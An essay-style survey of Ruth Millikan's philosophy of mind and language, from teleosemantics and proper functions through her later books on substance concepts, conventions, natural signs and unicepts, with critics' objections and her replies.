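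Millikan's theory can rule out small dark moving things as what a frog's perception is about, because swallowing a pellet does not feed the frog. It is less clear whether the theory can determine if the perception is about flies or about food. In "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (online 2023, print 2024), she objects to how philosophers have framed the problem. According to the abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Millikan Ruth'*, some have thought that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives a determinate answer about the frog. She complains that the resulting "outsize literature" has passed on serious confusions and left a simplistic picture of the theory.

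Millikan wrote *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* as a challenge to Dennett, who thought that there is always some freedom in interpreting what nature has designed things for. She agreed that it is sometimes vague what selection has favoured, but held that the vagueness is local and that most contents are determinate within fairly close limits. She also warned that a lack of evidence about the past does not mean that the past itself was indeterminate.

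This seems right for frogs. If flies are the only food that comes past, it makes no difference to a frog whether its signal means "fly" or "food". People distinguish the two, so for human thought Millikan has to find consumers that treat them differently. Inference is a good candidate, since someone who learns that a fly is poisonous will draw different conclusions about flies and about food.

"Rescuing Proper Functions" defends the historical definition in reply to Christie, Brusse and colleagues. According to Shea's *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024), they argue that the effects for which selection favoured a trait do not generally explain why the trait exists in a population, so theories of content should not rely on functions defined by those effects. Millikan's CV dates her paper to 2024, but it belongs to the 2022 volume of the *Australasian Philosophical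 Review*.

Millikan finds their paper interesting for the cases in which selection changes the environment and so changes the pressures that produced a trait. In an invented example, a rare grey moth is hard for birds to see. Grey moths multiply, and the birds learn to look for them. To explain the number of grey moths today, one must then cite the birds' learning as well as the camouflage.

Shea answers that a theory of content needs functions only to pick out the outcomes that natural selection has systematically stabilised. He wants a notion of function that helps explain representation, whatever biologists mean by the word, and he says Millikan originally introduced proper functions for the same reason. In 1989 she had likewise denied that she was analysing anyone's existing concept.

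The moth example doesn't refute her 1989 definition either. The definition requires that a grey moth's colour exist because the same colour hid its ancestors, and this is true even if other causes have kept grey moths scarce. Christie, Brusse and colleagues have a stronger case against anyone who uses functions to explain how common a trait is, but Millikan's theory of content doesn't depend on such explanations.

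## What did her later books add, up to 2017 and since?

Millikan wrote five more books in English after 1984, and they develop much that was already in the first. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Millikan and Her Critics* called the central aims of her first and most recent work "nearly identical". The later books add most on how a thinker keeps track of the same thing from one occasion to the next, and on how signs carry information.

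### Why reflection can't tell us what we mean

*White Queen Psychology and Other Essays for Alice* (1993) takes its name from the queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has sometimes believed six impossible things before breakfast. Most of the essays, including "Biosemantics", had appeared before. In the title essay Millikan rejects *meaning rationalism*, her term for the view that people can tell what their thoughts are about just by reflecting.

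Millikan's 1998 lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* goes through an argument of this kind step by step. For a naturalist the mind is part of nature, so knowing one's own thoughts can't be a special kind of knowledge with its own guarantee. Most of what people think about is outside their heads, and whatever happens inside a head could happen even if the thing outside didn't exist. A thought can therefore be empty without the thinker noticing. For example, people once called each other bilious, meaning that they had a certain temperament, but there turned out to be no such property. Someone can also have two thoughts of one thing, or a single thought that combines two things. Millikan says she made the second mistake every semester, when she mixed up Johnny with William or Susan with Jane in a new class. The same would happen if she knew a Dr. Peters and then met his identical twin, also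 Dr. Peters, without realising there were two of them.

Some philosophers answer that thoughts also have a "narrow" meaning, which depends only on what is in the head. Millikan thinks this does not solve the problem. It is as if she could think "this is thus" without knowing whether she was pointing at something or at empty space.

Millikan holds that knowing what one is thinking about means being able to recognise when one is thinking of it again. People do this whenever they reason. For example, someone told that Bill is older than Sam and that Sam is older than Tom can conclude that Bill is older than Tom only if both premises are about the same Sam. Someone who has confused two Sams will reason the same way and feel just as sure, but may reach a false conclusion.

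Cynthia and Graham Macdonald worry that people who know so little about their own meanings could hardly count as rational. Ryder and colleagues report Millikan's reply that psychologists can explain what people do by their *conceptions*, the ways each person identifies a thing. A patient who thanks the wrong Dr. Peters, for example, is acting sensibly given how he recognises his doctor. Her reply also means that reasoning well depends partly on the world, because even careful thinkers can contradict themselves if they have met a pair of twins and taken them for one person.

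Millikan held that meaning depends on things outside the head before Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke made the idea famous in the 1970s, so the position was not new in 1993. The title essay's subtitle, "The Last Myth of the Given", connects it with Sellars. He had denied that experiences carry their own meaning, and Millikan also denies that thoughts do.

### Recognising milk

*On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) contains Millikan's fullest account of how we can find and correct confused thoughts if reflection can't expose them. The book is mostly about concepts of *substances*, a term she uses more broadly than chemists do. A substance is anything we can learn something about on one occasion that will hold on another. Individuals, stuffs and kinds all qualify, for different reasons. Samples of water are alike because of water's chemical structure, and cats are alike mainly because of common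 ancestry. A child's teddy bear stays much the same from day to day because of ordinary physical laws.

A *substance concept* is an ability to recognise such a thing again. For example, a child meets milk in a bottle, in a glass, in a puddle on the table and in her mother's question "Do you want some milk?" If she can tell that it is the same stuff each time, what she learns from the puddle will help her with the glass. Millikan defines abilities by their history, as she does functions. To have an ability is to be disposed to succeed in the conditions that explain one's past successes, though one may fail in others.

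Suppose the child's parents sometimes fill her cup with soya drink and call it milk. She can't taste the difference, so she stores together what she learns about both liquids. Cow's milk gives her a stomach ache and soya doesn't, so she comes to believe both that milk makes her ill and that it doesn't. She couldn't have found the confusion by examining her thought of milk, but the contradiction gives her a reason to look for two liquids.

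Millikan thinks that people have mechanisms for noticing such conflicts, and that these would do the self-checking she had defended against Wittgenstein. As Shea (2023) describes them in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*, when two ways of applying a concept give inconsistent judgements, the thinker becomes less inclined to apply it in those ways. But Shea notes in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* that psychologists have hardly investigated whether people have such mechanisms.

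Richard Fumerton questioned whether concepts of substances come before concepts of properties, since a baby seems to recognise its mother by her smell and voice. Millikan answered that a baby can use a smell without having a concept of it. Responding to the smell is useful only because it helps the baby respond to its mother, so the concept is of her. This answer applies Millikan's 1984 theory, with the baby's later responses as the consumer.

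The American philosopher Louise Antony made a more basic objection in *Millikan and Her Critics*. She takes concepts to be words in a *language of thought*, an inner code the mind reasons in. In her view, concepts are for thinking about things, and Millikan's emphasis on recognising things shows a bias towards behaviourism, which explains the mind through outward behaviour. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan agrees concepts are for thinking, but replies that recognition is part of reasoning too, since drawing a conclusion from two beliefs about milk requires treating them as beliefs about the same stuff. She adds that the good parts of the language of thought are compatible with her view.

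Millikan and Antony also disagree about how to describe confusion. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Antony would say that a person who confuses them has two mental words and a false belief that jadeite is nephrite. Millikan says that the person has merged them into one confused concept. She argues that a mental word's identity depends on how the mind uses it, so two mental words that the mind treats as interchangeable have become one.

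Millikan's description fits most jade buyers better. They have never heard of jadeite or nephrite, so they have no pair of mental words to link. Antony's description fits a detective who wrongly decides two suspects are the same man. He may still remember which evidence came from which file, and he can separate the two suspects again if one turns out to have an alibi.

The last part of the 1984 book was already about identity and how a thinker can keep track of it. Shea thinks the 2000 book made an important contribution by showing that a single idea of real kinds covers individuals as well as many natural kinds and stuffs. He points out that Millikan left her theory of content mostly in the background in that book and brought it together with this idea only in 2017.

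### Clouds, tracks and words

In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), which came out of her Jean Nicod lectures, Millikan asks how purposes, natural signs and signs made to be used are related. People use the word "mean" for all three, as when they say that a friend means to catch the early train, that dark clouds mean rain and that the German word "Regen" means rain.

Millikan starts from the view that a person can have many purposes, including some that nobody intended. In *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2001), she gives the example of someone who blinks more often because other people have rewarded the blinks with smiles. The person hasn't noticed, but the purpose of the extra blinks is to get smiles. A speaker's purpose can also conflict with the purpose of the words. If someone says "lovely weather" in a downpour, the purpose of the words is to make hearers believe that the weather is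 lovely, while the speaker's purpose is to complain.

Her account of natural signs is less strict than Dretske's, which required a law of nature. For Millikan, a sign only has to correlate with what it signifies within some region, and for a reason. Borg (2018), in *Millikan, Meaning, and Minimalism*, explains this with bird tracks. In one forest, tracks of a certain shape mean pheasants, but in another, partridges leave identical tracks, so the tracks mean only that a pheasant or a partridge has passed. A hunter who knows which forest he is in can learn more from the same tracks.

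Natural signs can't be false, unlike signs made to be used, such as sentences and beavers' tail slaps. Millikan later wrote that dark clouds that bring snow are signs of snow, rather than false signs of rain.

Millikan thinks understanding speech is like reading tracks, because a hearer also has to know where a sign applies. Borg's example is the name "Jeremy", which refers to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in a discussion of utilitarianism and to the politician Jeremy Corbyn in a discussion of British politics in 2018. This fits Millikan's view that people perceive the world through speech. She thinks they usually do so without working out what the speaker is thinking. A small child who does not yet have any concept of belief can say "More juice!" and get her parents to believe that she wants some.

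Millikan's 1984 book already contained a theory of signs and distinguished what words mean from what a speaker uses them to do. Most of her work on natural signs came later. The first paper in her CV with "natural information" in its title dates from 2001.

### Conventions without rules

According to Epstein, by 2006 Millikan's work had greatly influenced the philosophy of biology but had less effect on the philosophy of language. He welcomed *Language: A Biological Model* (2005), a collection of ten essays, as an attempt to correct this. In it, Millikan (2005) opposes the common assumption that language is a matter of following prescriptive rules.

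She replaces the rules with copied patterns she calls conventions. People copy them partly because of precedent, and the patterns would probably not reappear if the precedents were lost. People can eat with a knife and fork without having any beliefs about why they do, and a convention can survive even if most people ignore it. Some conventions spread because they help people coordinate, and language conventions do so largely by mapping words onto the world.

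Because conventions don't bind anyone, speakers can use them for other purposes. In one of the essays, an armed robber smiles and says, "I entreat you to hand over your money." People normally use "I entreat you" to make polite requests, but the robber is making a demand. He has not broken a rule of English, and the words keep their usual function, as they do in a lie.

Epstein finds the definition of convention plausible but too quick. Driving on the right is probably more likely to appear without precedent than making fire by rubbing sticks together, yet driving on the right is the convention. He also imagines a man who washes floors with ammonia because other people do and he trusts them to have found the best method. The man relies on precedent, but his behaviour hardly seems conventional.

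These cases show that the definition needs work. They are less of a problem for her account of language, since children say "dog" because they have heard other people say it, and another sound would have worked as well.

Epstein sees the main novelty as Millikan's starting from convention and bringing in proper functions later. The book also reprints her paper on *pushmi-pullyu* representations, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. These describe a situation and direct action at once. A parent who says "No, Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers" tells Johnny both what people do and what he should do. The bee dance is another example, because it shows where the nectar is and sends the bees there.

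Emma Borg, a British philosopher of language, raised a harder problem at a symposium in Stockholm in honour of Millikan's Schock Prize. A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage around the corner." The driver will take this to mean that the garage is open and sells petrol. The problem is whether that is part of what the sentence means or something the driver works out. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on what the sentence usually does in the relevant *domain*, the range of situations in which people use it in that way. If the domain is English as a whole, the sentence means only that there is a garage around the corner, but if it is conversations with stranded drivers, the sentence may also mean that the garage is open. Borg argues that Millikan identifies signs by their functions and functions by their domains, so Millikan needs an independent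 way to identify domains.

Millikan accepts that there is no sharp line between what words mean and what hearers work out, because new uses turn into conventions gradually. Borg anticipates this answer and warns that too much vagueness could blur the difference between lying and misleading. For example, the passer-by who knows that the garage is shut has lied only if "open" is part of what his sentence means.

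Millikan can give a better answer by appealing to the history of copying. In her 2017 book she holds that the meaning of an expression depends on which earlier uses the speaker copied it from. The passer-by put his sentence together from "there is", "garage" and "around the corner", which he has heard in all sorts of conversations, so their history doesn't make being open part of what the sentence means. Blackjack players copy "Hit me" from other players, and it has its own meaning at the card table. This account handles the garage and clear cases like blackjack, but Borg's question has no definite answer for phrases that are only beginning to acquire a separate history.

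### From concepts to unicepts

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan takes up Immanuel Kant's question of how knowledge is possible and gives it a naturalist answer. She begins by describing the world as "clumpy". Most possible combinations of properties never occur, and the things that do exist form clumps, such as rabbits or Gothic cathedrals. Because the members of a clump share many properties for a reason, an animal that has learned something about a few rabbits can usually apply it to the next one.

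To do this, the animal has to recognise rabbits. Millikan calls the mechanism that recognises one thing in its various appearances a *unitracker*. The unitracker passes the information it picks up to a *unicept*, one individual's private means of gathering and connecting information about that thing. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) compares a unicept to a node in a vast network of associations, though she says too little is known about the brain to guess how unicepts are built.

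A unicept belongs to one person, whereas philosophers have usually thought of a concept as something that many people share and that comes with a definition or a typical example. A unicept refers to whatever it has been collecting information about. In Millikan's example, Bing meets Tweedledee, Bang meets Tweedledum, and they remember exactly the same things about the man each met. Millikan explains in *Reply to Nick Shea* that their unicepts are still of different men, because the information came from different men.

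Conversely, people with different unicepts can talk about the same thing. Suppose a vet tells a blind neighbour that cats can't taste sugar. Her unicept of cats comes from years of examinations and X-rays, while his comes from fur, purring and what people have told him. Both have been collecting information about cats, and both learned the word "cat" by copying from the same long line of earlier uses. So when he hears the word, he adds the new fact to what he already knows about cats, even though he and the vet recognise them in different ways.

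A unitracker's proper function determines what it is supposed to track, and that function may come from an inherited mechanism. Ducklings, for example, inherit a mechanism for imprinting on their mother. If a duckling's mother is Samantha, the mechanism's function is to make a unitracker for Samantha, even if no earlier duckling ever met her.

Shea asked how this would work for things that don't seem to form clumps, such as a short-lived musical genre or a particular shade of colour. Millikan answered that a genre is a real kind because composers learn from each other, so their works share many features. She said colours are properties, not kinds. Her answer about genres is convincing. But people think about shades of colour too, and calling them properties doesn't explain how a unicept comes to be about one shade rather than the one next to it.

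A review of *Beyond Concepts* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* called the book "a great philosophical achievement" but disputed Millikan's argument that people can't share unicepts because each person has their own ways of recognising things. The reviewer imagines someone who sees a lion out of its cage and then hears it roar angrily. That person recognises the lion first by sight and then by sound, yet puts both facts into one unicept. If one person's unicept can draw on different methods, the reviewer argues, two people who use different methods might also have the same unicept.

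Millikan has since given the simpler reason that a unicept is a particular thing in a particular person. Two people could have identical unicepts, but they couldn't share one, just as they couldn't share a memory. This answers the reviewer, but it makes her claim less surprising, since people who believe in shared concepts can agree that everyone has their own memories.

She has also softened her view of concepts. In 2017 she wrote that "there are no such things as empirical concepts". In her reply to Shea, she says she isn't denying that concepts exist and doesn't want to replace them with unicepts. She thinks two people who use a word and understand each other exactly probably share a concept. Yet in *Unicepts*, written for the same exchange, she asks why one should replace concepts and denies that there is any such thing as "the concept 'knowledge'". Shea thinks she could be read as offering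 a better theory of concepts under a new name. He adds that, on her own theory, her unicept of unicepts and a rival's unicept of concepts are probably about the same thing.

The word "unicept" predates the 2017 book; Ryder and colleagues mention it in 2013. The idea that people identify the same thing in different ways was in the 1984 book, under the confusing name "intension". The account of natural information is newer. Millikan now holds that something carries information only for an animal that can use it as a sign. Akagi's review *Beyond Concepts* (2019) compares this to the way something is food only for an animal that can eat it, and praises the 2017 book as systematic philosophy. Akagi also notes that Millikan leaves readers to judge whether real brains contain unitrackers.

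### How children learn 40,000 words

Since 2017 Millikan has written mainly about language and how it connects with the world. A 2018 paper is about words that have a use but don't represent anything. In 2022 she returned to *selfsigns*, signs in which something stands for itself. In "Would you please go!", for instance, the person addressed is part of the sign, because nobody can tell who is supposed to go without identifying that person.

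The University of Connecticut announced that Millikan would give the Sanders Lecture, "40,000 Words in 14 Years", at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association on 24 February 2022. The same figures appear in an argument in her *Unicepts*. A normal child learns about 40,000 words by the age of 14, nearly eight a day. If every word came with a shared definition, adults would have to pass on 40,000 definitions, yet neither they nor the children have any idea how they do it. Philosophers who try to define "knowledge" or "freedom" can't even agree, although they are supposed to have learned the definitions from their elders.

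Millikan's theory requires much less of the child. Ryder and colleagues explain that knowing a word can be enough to start collecting information. A girl who overhears that a weasel got into the henhouse can begin a unicept of weasels before she has seen one or can tell one from a stoat. Definitions matter only for a few expressions, such as "royal flush".

This is a strong argument against shared definitions, but it doesn't rule out every kind of shared concept. Children may be born with similar ways of grouping things and so arrive at similar concepts from a few examples. Millikan would answer by pointing to Helen Keller, who wrote fluently about clouds and the colour red. But most children, unlike Keller, share the usual experiences, which may be part of why they learn so fast.

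Her latest writing also puts less emphasis on the role of language in thought. In 2001 she called public language "constitutive of developed human thought". In 2025, Millikan told the philosopher Alison Springle that she was no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought, the kind that states how things are, requires language to come before or with it. She still thinks that language helps such thought enormously. She added that the inferential links between unicepts differ from person to person and don't depend on one's language, which takes her a little further from Sellars and Brandom.
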